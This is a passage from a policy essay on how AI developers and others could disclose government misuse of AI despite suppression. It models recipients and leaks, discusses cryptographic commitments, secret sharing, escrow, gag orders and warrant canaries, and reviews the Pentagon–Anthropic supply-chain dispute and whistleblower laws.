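| A leak costs 400 instead of 50 | 1 | 85.0 |
| Almost any suppression hits everyone: c = 0.95 | 1 | 100.0 |
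| The executive is probably honest: c = 0.01, p = 0.02 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Only one report in ten describes an abuse | 1 | 9.0 |

One recipient is best when adding a second would increase the loss from leaks by more than it reduces the loss from suppression. With the starting numbers, a second recipient reduces the loss from suppression by 17.5 and increases the loss from leaks by about 2.4. If the loss from a leak were more than about 370, the second recipient would no longer be worth adding. Leaking a working method for making a biological weapon might do that much harm, but leaking the name of an agency that uses an AI model is very unlikely to.

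The last row matters because recipients can leak routine reports as well as alarming ones, while suppressing a report does harm only if it had something to expose. This is the best argument for sending ordinary technical reports to one regulator. But a seizure of power could be far more than twice as bad as a leak. If only one report in a hundred revealed an abuse, but hiding that report did a hundred times as much harm as a leak, four recipients would again be best.

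The model counts every leak only as a harm, but a leak to a newspaper may also expose the abuse. Including that benefit would make extra recipients look better than they do in the table. The model also leaves out the chance that a recipient acts on a false alarm, and including that risk would make extra recipients look worse.

### Copies, pieces and votes

These results hold only if every recipient gets the whole report and can act alone. If the developer gives each of three recipients a different piece, and all three pieces are needed to understand the abuse, the executive has to suppress only one recipient. With c = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the chance of failure rises to 0.91.

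Laffont and Martimort's method divides information among regulators, which limits what each can sell or leak, whereas Besley and Prat's copies it, which makes silence more expensive to buy. Dividing is safer when each piece is useful by itself, such as when one recipient checks a model's hacking ability and another checks who has used it. Cryptographers can also split a record so that any two of three holders can rebuild it.

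Voting has a similar drawback. If two out of three recipients must agree before anyone can act, the chance of suppression in the example is 0.65, the same as with one recipient. A majority rule does guard against one reckless or partisan recipient, so a designer could require a majority to publish the full report but let any single recipient announce that a serious report exists.

### When each recipient assumes another will act

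Extra recipients can also make each other less careful. After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the sites less secure. He argued that guards may shirk because each relies on the others, and that a larger force is more likely to include a traitor who can disable the rest. He also warned of overcompensation, where people take greater risks because they feel protected. Legislators might, for example, give an agency a more dangerous AI system because they believe five bodies are watching it.

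Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's conclusion depends on numbers nobody has. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn assumed instead that each new guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then becomes far more effective than it ever does in Sagan's version, and its effectiveness never collapses. More guards can also make each one braver and allow rules that require two people to be present for a dangerous task.

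The same change matters for disclosure. Suppose one recipient alone has a 50% chance of resisting suppression, and each extra recipient reduces every recipient's chance by 15% of its current level. With the other starting numbers, three recipients are best and four are almost as good. If each extra recipient instead reduces the chance by 15 percentage points, two are best, and three are slightly more likely to fail completely than one.

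In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three concerns. But the results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they cannot show how often real officials shirk.

A disclosure rule can reduce shirking by giving each recipient a separate duty and a deadline. An evaluator might have ten days to judge whether the technical claims are plausible, while a state attorney general has the same ten days to decide whether to demand more records. Each would sign its answer, so neither could excuse inaction by saying it thought someone else was handling the matter. If a recipient missed the deadline, the others would automatically receive a notice.

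### Judging real candidates

Committees and courts outside the executive's control are natural recipients, but they belong to the same national government. State agencies, foreign AI institutes, independent evaluators, auditors and rival developers can add different kinds of independence. The table lists what might cause each recipient to fail at the same time as others.

| Recipient | Main advantage | What it may share with other recipients |
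|---|---|---|
| State agencies | A president cannot dismiss their heads. | Federal grants, and the risk that Congress overrides state AI laws |
| Foreign AI institutes | They answer to another government. | US export controls, and reliance on American intelligence |
| Independent evaluators | They can understand technical evidence. | The developer's permission, the same donors, and a small pool of experts |
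| Auditors | They are used to checking records against claims. | Fees from the company they audit |
| Rival developers | They have expertise and a motive to expose a competitor. | Government contracts, and a need for official approval to release models |

**State agencies** are most useful in scenario B, where the federal executive acts alone. States hold separate elections, and some will usually have leaders from the opposing party. Sending a report to two states led by different parties would also protect against a quiet agreement between politicians from the same party. But one federal law could end every state's right to receive reports at once.

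**Foreign institutes** are harder for a US president to silence. The president could still try to stop developers from sending them reports, perhaps with export controls like those on the two Anthropic models. Britain's AI Security Institute works with its American counterpart, and a British government might not want to risk that relationship by exposing an ally's abuse. A foreign government could also keep the information for its own use. A developer could reduce that risk by sending a foreign institute only what it needs to recognise an abuse, such as which agency has access and for what stated purpose.

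**Independent evaluators** do not answer to any government, but they often depend on the developer. METR and Redwood Research could examine OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face attack only on terms that OpenAI accepted. In scenarios A and C, company leaders could cut off every evaluator's access on the same day. A legal right of access would make this harder. Two evaluators that have the same main donor or regularly hire each other's staff may be closer to one recipient than two, so a designer should also check for these ties.

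Auditors have a conflict of interest because the company they audit can replace them if they cause trouble. If an outside body chose the auditor and companies paid for audits through a common fund, no auditor would have to please the company to keep its job. That body must be outside the executive, or the executive could pick friendly auditors for every developer at once.

**Rival developers** would be the quickest to understand a technical report and the most likely to exploit it, so they should not receive one another's training methods or exact computing figures. They could still exchange short notices about the government, for example that an agency had asked for a model with its safeguards removed. If five companies received the same request, each would learn that it was not alone and could refuse more easily. The companies would need rules against using the notices to coordinate prices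 or releases. In scenario C, the notices could also warn conspirators at one company that another had refused.

For a sensitive report about government use of AI inside the country, a reasonable group might be a state attorney general, a foreign institute, an independent evaluator and a congressional committee that includes both parties. The designer can test the group by listing who appoints, pays, licenses and can prosecute each member. If one name appears beside all four members, the group has a common cause of failure. All four also depend on the developer to send the report, so a single order to the developer could stop every copy. The copies should therefore go out at the same time, on a fixed date, without waiting for anyone's approval.

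Bunn suggested using mock attacks to measure how well guard forces of different sizes perform. A disclosure system could run similar drills by sending recipients invented reports and recording which of them noticed the problem and how long they took. Independent organisers should run the drills, because no recipient will want to find that it shirks. The results could replace some of the guesses about inattention and shirking, but they would show much less about how a recipient behaves when a president threatens its budget or staff.

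## Publishing proof that a confidential record exists

If a president silences everyone who received a confidential report, the public may never learn that the report existed. A developer can make the report's existence harder to hide by publishing a short code on the day it files the report. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but it later lets anyone check that a released report is the original. Officials can still suppress the report, but outsiders will know that it exists.

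### How a commitment works

The code comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string.

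Suppose Northfield AI, the invented developer from the earlier notice, reports in confidence that the Office of Public Order has been using Northfield's unreleased model inside the country since March 3.

1. Northfield adds a long random number to the end of the report.
2. It hashes the report and the number together and publishes the resulting string, which is called a commitment.
3. It gives the regulator the report and the number, and keeps copies of both.
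4. When the need for secrecy ends, either of them publishes the report and the number, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the strings.

If the regulator releases a version saying that the office was only "testing" the model, the strings will not match.

The random number is necessary because short reports are easy to guess. If a reporting form offers 15 departments, 365 start dates and five purposes, it allows only 27,375 different reports. A laptop could hash them all in under a second and see which one matched the published string. A random number of 256 binary digits prevents this, because a guesser would have to try every possible number with every possible report. The random number also stops two identical reports from producing the same string.

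A match shows that nobody changed the report, but the report may still be false or incomplete. If Northfield wrote that five officials had access when 50 did, the string would still match. But Northfield could not change its account later, and once the report came out, an employee who knew the truth could point to the false statement.

### Anthropic's list of unpublished software flaws

AI developers already use commitments. By April 2026 Anthropic had found thousands of software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, more than 99% of them still unrepaired. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of documents describing some of the flaws. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. They acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about the contents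 of a file, which "could be empty".

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of software flaws, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. A new entry shows only a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, the entry also shows how serious the flaw is, and after the disclosure period ends, it names the software. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list, marked as withdrawn. A rule for AI reports should also keep withdrawn entries visible, because outsiders would have nothing to ask about if an entry disappeared completely.

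The dates are less reliable because Anthropic takes them from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the hash. This matters little for software flaws, but a developer accused of hiding an incident would have reason to claim an early date. An outside body should therefore record when it receives each hash.

That body also needs a log that nobody can secretly edit. *Right to History* (2026) describes a working example, Certificate Transparency, which publicly records the digital certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one string represents the whole log. If someone alters an old entry, the final string changes, and anyone who saved the earlier string can detect the change. Checking a log of 80 million events takes only about 3 kilobytes of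 proof.

*Right to History* proposes a similar log for the actions of AI agents. If a government agency published one string a day for its AI logs, deleting an embarrassing request later would leave a mismatch that an auditor could find.

### Secret court orders

US judges often order technology companies to hand over a user's data, seal the order, and forbid the company to tell the user. The seals should be temporary, but judges frequently forget to lift them. Judge Stephen Smith proposed giving each sealed order a public cover sheet with basic facts about it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that can reveal less about each order than a cover sheet would, while also proving more.

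Everyone involved posts to a public log. The system relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a reader verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

| Who posts | What they publish | What it proves | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to each order, and the date its seal expires | The order existed by that date | The target and the data ordered |
| Investigating agency | A commitment to its request for data, with a proof | The request matches a judge's order | The request itself |
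| Company | A commitment to its response, with a proof | It handed over only what the order and request covered | The user's data |
| Courts together | Totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google | The total is correct | Each judge's own figure |

In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. With this system, no judge would have posted a commitment to the forged orders, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof.

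To calculate a total, each judge splits their figure into 12 random-looking pieces and sends one to each of 12 federal appeals courts. If there were only three courts, a judge who had issued seven orders might send 50, −81 and 38, which add up to seven. Each court adds up the pieces it receives from all the judges, and the courts then combine their sums. Nobody learns any judge's figure unless all the courts collude or someone breaks into every one of them.

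Frankle and colleagues tested the system on one computer with 16 processor cores, using random data to imitate the courts. Each proof was 287 bytes and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make, and at most about a third of a second to check. For a total across 1,000 judges, the appeals courts' share of the work took less than 20 seconds. Harder questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders, took tens of minutes for a few hundred judges. These running times are short for statistics published once or twice a year, but a test on one machine is little evidence of whether busy courts would use the system properly.

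The proofs also require a one-time setup with secret random values, and anyone who kept those values could forge proofs. The researchers suggest that several institutions, ideally from different branches of government, generate the values together. Forgery is then prevented if at least one institution destroys its part.

According to MIT News, if a court decides not to release an order, people will know that it refused. Even a commitment can reveal too much. In a quiet district, criminals who learned that the local judge had approved surveillance might change their behaviour, so the design lets a judge post on behalf of a larger group of courts. An AI developer could instead post one commitment every week, with "nothing to report" in the hidden record when that was true. The timing would then reveal nothing, and everyone would notice if a week were missing.

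The system works best when the agency and the company do not trust each other. If the agency sends the company a request that differs from the one it committed to, the company can tell the judge. This helps in scenario B, where the company is not part of the executive's plot. In scenario C, where the two plot together, they can post nothing or post matching false records. Frankle and colleagues hope that a trial judge would catch this when the data became evidence, but a leader who spies on opponents may never take them to court.

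### Proving that officials followed a secret rule

Sometimes the rules are secret too. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park (2017) proposed a public log on which an agency could prove that a hidden record obeyed a hidden rule. The agency could not backdate its entries, and one version would charge it a fee if it broke a rule, while keeping the record hidden. They describe the design as efficient and suitable for Ethereum, a public blockchain. The running times above come from the later system, which both of them helped build.

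A proof that an agency followed a secret rule is not very reassuring if the rule is bad, so someone outside the executive still has to read the rule. The NSA could have proved that its bulk collection of phone records matched the surveillance court's secret interpretation of the law, though other courts later found the programme unlawful.

Such proofs are more useful for showing that officials treat everyone the same. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) points out that regulators who disclose their algorithmic tools risk making them easy to evade. Disclosing the secret threshold in the US framework for reviewing AI models would carry the same risk. The NSA could instead publish a commitment to the threshold before it tested any models, then prove that it had applied the same threshold to each one. Developers would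 not learn how to score just below it, and officials could not set a stricter one for a company the president disliked.

### Proofs about AI systems

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) presents a way to prove to auditors that an approved model produced a particular output from approved data, without revealing the model. If inspectors had checked a model for hidden loyalties, an agency could use such proofs to show that it was running that model and not an altered copy. But the proofs would cover only the outputs the agency chose to include.

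*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could provide the public with certificates about AI systems without anyone needing to trust an auditor. It says the proofs are not yet efficient enough to use at scale. It also warns that a company could leave out a small change with large consequences, and that proving no such change exists will be difficult.

Some claims depend on an outside judgement or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general method can verify all such claims while keeping the underlying data secret. For example, a business partner who wants a laboratory to confirm that a secret molecule works has to submit the molecule, which reveals it. Deciding whether an official's request to an AI model amounts to political spying is also a judgement, and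 whoever makes it has to read the request.

The same researchers found that the problem can be avoided if the person or laboratory making the judgement cryptographically signs each answer. An inspector could read an agency's AI logs and sign a verdict on each request, and the agency could then prove to the public that every request in a committed log had passed. The public would not need to see the logs, but a captured inspector could approve anything.

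### Splitting a record among five holders

A commitment is of little use if the executive destroys every copy of the report. Secret sharing splits the report into pieces that reveal nothing until enough holders combine them, which guards against destruction with less risk of a leak than handing out full copies.

A common way to split a key among several holders uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. The developer encrypts the report and chooses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret key. Each of five holders gets a different point on the curve. Any three can work out the curve, find the key and open the report. Two cannot learn anything about the key, because a parabola through their points could cross the axis at any height.

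In the three-of-five scheme, three holders must collude to leak the report, and the executive must silence three holders to block it. The table compares this scheme with two alternatives, using the starting values from the earlier model of suppression and leaks (c = 0.3, p = 0.5 and q = 0.05).

| Scheme | Holders needed to leak | Holders silenced to block | Chance of blocking | Chance of a leak |
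|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 2 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.001 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.00003 |

A two-of-five threshold is best when suppression is the main worry, as with a report that an agency is using AI on people inside the country. Four-of-five suits a record that could help someone build a weapon, but the executive can then block disclosure by silencing just two holders.

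Splitting also changes the earlier result for a leak that does 400 units of harm. One recipient was better than several with full copies, with an expected loss of 85, but two-of-five splitting lowers that loss to about 52. The comparison somewhat favors splitting, because a recipient with a full copy can read it and raise the alarm, while a holder with one piece cannot tell whether the record matters. Secret sharing is therefore better for preserving evidence than for giving a warning. Like other recipients, the holders should be independent of one another.

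The developer could hand out pieces of an empty file, and nobody would know until the holders combined them. Opening a few routine records at random each year would make this riskier for the developer.

### Release on a fixed date

The holders also need to know when to open the record. In an escrow arrangement, a third party keeps the record and releases it only under stated conditions, such as a court order or a particular date. Under release by default, the record comes out on a fixed date unless an independent body extends the secrecy.

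The executive was responsible for releasing the surveillance court's March 2026 opinion within 180 days, but did nothing. With an escrow, the same inaction would have led to publication.

Who can grant the extensions matters. A 1992 US law required the government to release its records on President Kennedy's assassination in full by October 2017, unless the president certified that release would cause serious harm. The government released most of the records, but Presidents Trump and Biden postponed the rest, and parts of thousands of documents stayed secret until 2025. The deadline worked fairly well for 50-year-old records, but a president hiding a current abuse would use the same exception every time.

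For AI records, a court with its own technical advisers could decide on extensions. Each could last at most 90 days, and the court would publicly announce it and give a general reason. If the court did not decide in time, the holders would release the record. If the record might help someone build a weapon, they would send it to senior legislators from both parties instead of publishing it.

The executive could still try to stop the holders directly. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. A holder who has promised secrecy is in a weaker position than a newspaper. In 1980 the court ruled against a former CIA officer who published a book without the agency's approval, even though the government did not argue that the book contained classified information.

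A developer can probably put its own unclassified business records in escrow under an ordinary contract. But no contract can authorise someone to publish classified government records, so including an agency's AI logs in the escrow would require an act of Congress. Congress set a release date for government secrets in the Kennedy law, but a president might argue that the Constitution gives him the final say over current secrets. The courts have not settled how far Congress can go if he objects.

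If no report appears by the release date, someone needs the right to demand it. The law could let a state attorney general or any member of the relevant congressional committee ask a judge to order the record opened within ten days. If the developer or agency had deliberately destroyed the record, the judge could presume its contents were damaging, as federal judges can already do with electronic evidence in civil cases. The law should also require an explanation for every commitment that stays unopened. Otherwise, a plotter could commit to an honest report and a false one on the same day, then open whichever was more convenient.

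## Keeping disclosure possible under secrecy orders and retaliation

An executive branch that wants to stop a developer from publishing a notice or putting a record in escrow can forbid it, or leave it legal and punish the developer severely for doing it.

### What an executive can use against a willing discloser

Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A developer's own test results normally fall outside that definition, unless the developer ran the tests under a government contract. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the executive branch applies that rule to itself, and a president can rewrite it.

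Under US law, by contrast, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. If Congress passed a rule like this for AI, a developer would need permission to publish its own findings.

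Contracts can restrict the disclosure of information that cannot be classified. A standard Pentagon clause has long forbidden contractors to release unclassified information about a contract without an official's approval. A law that requires publication can override such a clause, because a contract does not cancel a legal duty. SB 53 offers less protection because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

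Prosecution mainly threatens individuals. The Espionage Act of 1917 has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, who had worked for an NSA contractor, to 63 months in prison for sending a news site one classified report about Russian hacking. A company that publishes its own unclassified records runs much less risk, but an employee may not be sure which records are unclassified.

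The executive can also punish people without a trial by revoking their security clearances, and judges have rarely questioned such decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. In April 2025, President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The same order suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the company where Krebs worked, and he resigned within days. A disclosure rule can give staff some protection by having the company sign its reports without naming any employee.

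A government can damage a whole company by cancelling its contracts or cutting off its products, as the June 12 directive did to two of Anthropic's models. The main protection is the law against retaliation, which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has tested.

### Gag orders

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records from a phone or internet company without a judge's approval. If a senior official certifies that disclosure could cause harm, such as endangering national security or interfering with an investigation, the company is not allowed to tell the customer or the public that the letter exists.

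Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a national security letter with a gag order in 2004 and sued under the name John Doe. He could not identify himself as the recipient until 2010, and a judge lifted the rest of the gag order only in 2015.

Congress improved the procedure that year. A company can now tell the government that it wants a judge to review the gag, and the government then has 30 days to ask a court to uphold it. The FBI must also reconsider each gag when it closes the investigation, or after three years if the investigation is still open. A federal appeals court upheld this system in 2017.

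These rules still favour secrecy, because the gag takes effect before a judge sees it and stays in force during the review. That may be acceptable for a letter about one suspect, but if the secret were that an agency had demanded a model with its safeguards removed, the abuse could be over before the review was finished.

### Ranges and statements that lapse

Companies have also fought for the right to publish how many such demands they receive. In 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report containing exact figures. The FBI replied that the figures were classified, and Twitter sued. In 2023 a federal appeals court read classified evidence and ruled for the government, accepting that foreign adversaries could learn from exact figures which services the government was watching. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

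The law lets companies publish ranges instead. A company can report each type of demand separately in bands of 1,000, or combine all types in narrower bands. The narrowest band, 0–99, is for a combined total covering a whole year.

These bands would be almost useless for AI. Suppose Northfield AI, the invented developer from the earlier notice, received three secret demands for special access to its models in a year. It would report "0–99", the same as if it had received none. A better rule would make zero a separate category. The government could object that a change from zero to one would reveal to an enemy that something has begun. The objection is serious if the demand concerns a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, since the suspect might switch to another service. It is weaker if an agency wants the model for its own use, because there is no suspect to alert.

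Another method is the warrant canary. A company regularly publishes a statement such as "we have received no secret orders" and stops publishing it when an order arrives. Reddit included one in its report for 2014 and left it out of the next year's report. Its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company that regularly states it has received no secret order may legally stop saying so once it receives one. The company can argue that the government may order it to keep quiet but may not force it to publish a lie. The government can reply that the company designed the silence to reveal the order, so the silence breaks the gag. No US court has settled the question. Australia has settled it for one type of warrant, used to find journalists' sources, by making it a crime to disclose either that such a warrant exists or that it does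 not.

Lapsed statements are also hard to interpret. Apple said in its first transparency report, in 2013, that it had never received an order under one section of US surveillance law. Later reports omitted the sentence, and outsiders could not tell whether Apple had received an order or had changed its wording to fit new reporting rules. A canary is therefore a poor substitute for a legal right to report, but a developer can start using one without a new law.

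### Britain's secret order to Apple

In January 2025 the British government ordered Apple to give officials a way to read customers' encrypted data. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which forbids recipients to reveal a notice's existence without the government's permission. It affected Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts online backups so that even Apple cannot read them.

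The Washington Post made the order public on February 7, citing unnamed sources. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain. It said it had never built a back door and never would, but it did not confirm the order.

Apple challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The tribunal held a private hearing in March, while news organisations and American legislators urged it to open the proceedings. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the order, wanted to keep even the existence of the case and the names of the parties secret. On April 7 the judges refused, finding that revealing these details would not harm national security. They did not say whether the press reports were accurate.

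The tribunal later planned to hear the dispute on assumed facts. Lawyers would argue about whether such an order would be lawful if it existed, without the government having to admit that it did. This technique is useful for AI cases because a court can rule in public on what an agency may do without confirming what it has done.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British users, and Apple said it still could not offer the setting to new users in Britain. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the second order remains in force, because the Home Office does not normally confirm or deny such orders.

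Publicity, which depended on a leak, brought in a foreign government with more influence than Apple's customers had, and the reported result protected Americans more than the British. Britain already had independent review, because a judicial commissioner has to approve these notices, but the commissioner had no duty to tell the public that a notice existed.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic could describe the Pentagon's demand in public because their dispute involved no gag order. The question was what consequences the company would face for doing so.

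According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the agencies' terms of use allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

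Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it may do and that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time to request exceptions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

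On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier who might sabotage its systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would mean treating it as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

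Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. As of September, no other American company had received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

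### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin held in her final ruling in August that the government had punished the company for its speech. She struck down the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors, and the designation under the first law.

The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance during the two years the restrictions had been in place, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In its memo, the Pentagon said the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close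 here" on a contract.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, voting two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

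A supplier that announces its limits gives the customer a chance to go elsewhere, whereas a saboteur hides them. Her distinction matters for disclosure because, if the law treats the two alike, companies have a reason to keep quiet about what their models will refuse to do.

Both cases continue. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In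 California, the government's appeal against Lin's earlier, temporary order was still pending in October. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

### What publicity changed

According to Lin, the government punished Anthropic for going public. Going public was also the basis of Anthropic's best legal defence, because a company that had refused in private would have had no public speech to protect. It also brought support from retired military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google, who filed briefs on Anthropic's side.

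The lawsuit also made the government narrow its claims. Hegseth had forbidden contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic received some of the documents behind the designation only after it sued.

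The Pentagon did not change its policy. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services, and he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The public also did not learn whether the Pentagon was using AI to watch Americans. Anthropic could reveal only what the Pentagon had asked permission to do, because it cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do.

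More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about doing business with it, and the company estimated that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic could afford to fight, and the government still wanted to use Mythos. A small developer that relied on one agency might have accepted the terms, and nobody outside the company and the agency would have heard about them.

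A legal duty to publish such demands would help small developers most. If every company had to file the same kind of notice, officials would find it harder to call any one company's notice hostile. The duty would not stop the government from punishing a company for refusing a demand, but the public would know what the company had refused.

### Whistleblowers

If a company is under a secrecy order, fears retaliation or is taking part in the abuse, disclosure depends on its employees. The table compares the protection that three laws offer them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill that senators from both parties introduced in May 2025. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

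| | SB 53 | EU law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
| Who may receive the report? | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer, or a national or EU authority | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or a manager |
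| Is the press included? | No | Yes, under certain conditions | No |

SB 53 protects only employees with safety duties. An engineer who maintains accounts for government customers might be the first to see an agency misusing a model, but may have no such duties. A federal authority that receives a report may answer to the abuser, so the state attorney general is a safer choice in scenario B, where the federal executive acts alone. The federal bill covers more people and adds Congress as a recipient of reports, so it is the stronger of the two American texts against abuse by a president.

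The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is the only one of the three that protects someone who goes to the press. Usually the person must first report to an authority and wait up to three months, or six in complicated cases, for it to act. They may go public immediately if danger to the public is imminent, or if they have good reason to think the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. The collusion exception fits scenario C, where company and government act together. From August 2026 the EU's AI Act extended the directive's protection to people who report breaches of that Act.

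But the AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the directive leaves the rules on classified information in place. Someone could have protection for exposing a police force's illegal use of AI, but probably not for exposing an intelligence agency.

None of these laws lets an employee give classified information to a reporter. US federal employees have some protection when they give the press unclassified information about serious wrongdoing. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights, because an agency regulation, not a statute, had prohibited the disclosure. Employees who disclose classified information are protected mainly when they take it to inspectors general or the congressional intelligence committees.

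Even that route can pass through the executive. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained to an inspector general, Michael Atkinson, about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent, and the law gave the acting director of national intelligence seven days to send it to Congress. The acting director withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. Atkinson then told the House Intelligence Committee that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents, and within about two weeks public pressure had forced the complaint's release. Trump fired Atkinson the following April. An AI law should let a cleared employee take classified evidence directly to the senior members of both parties on those committees.

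### A checklist for a disclosure rule

Each item below has a security cost, and the time limits are only suggestions.

1. **Fix the duties in statute.** The law should list the facts that developers and agencies must disclose, and state that no contract or agency order can waive them. The objection is that legislators cannot predict which facts will become dangerous, and correcting a mistake could take them years. A court could have the power to suspend one item for 90 days while Congress considers a change.

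2. **Send reports to all recipients at once.** If a regulator receives a report first, it has time to stop the other copies. But sending every copy together also means that nobody can catch a mistake before it spreads. Developers should therefore keep working attack methods and model weights out of these reports altogether.

3. **Give agencies no veto over unclassified content.** An agency could see a public notice 48 hours before publication and ask a judge to block part of it, but silence would count as consent. Security officials will object that a company may not see which facts would reveal a secret in combination. They are sometimes right, which is why they need the 48 hours.

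4. **Set a deadline for secrecy claims.** If a judge blocks a passage for the moment, the agency should have ten days to identify the expected harm and say when it will end. Otherwise the passage comes out. An overworked agency could miss the deadline and lose a real secret, so the judge should be able to grant one short extension.

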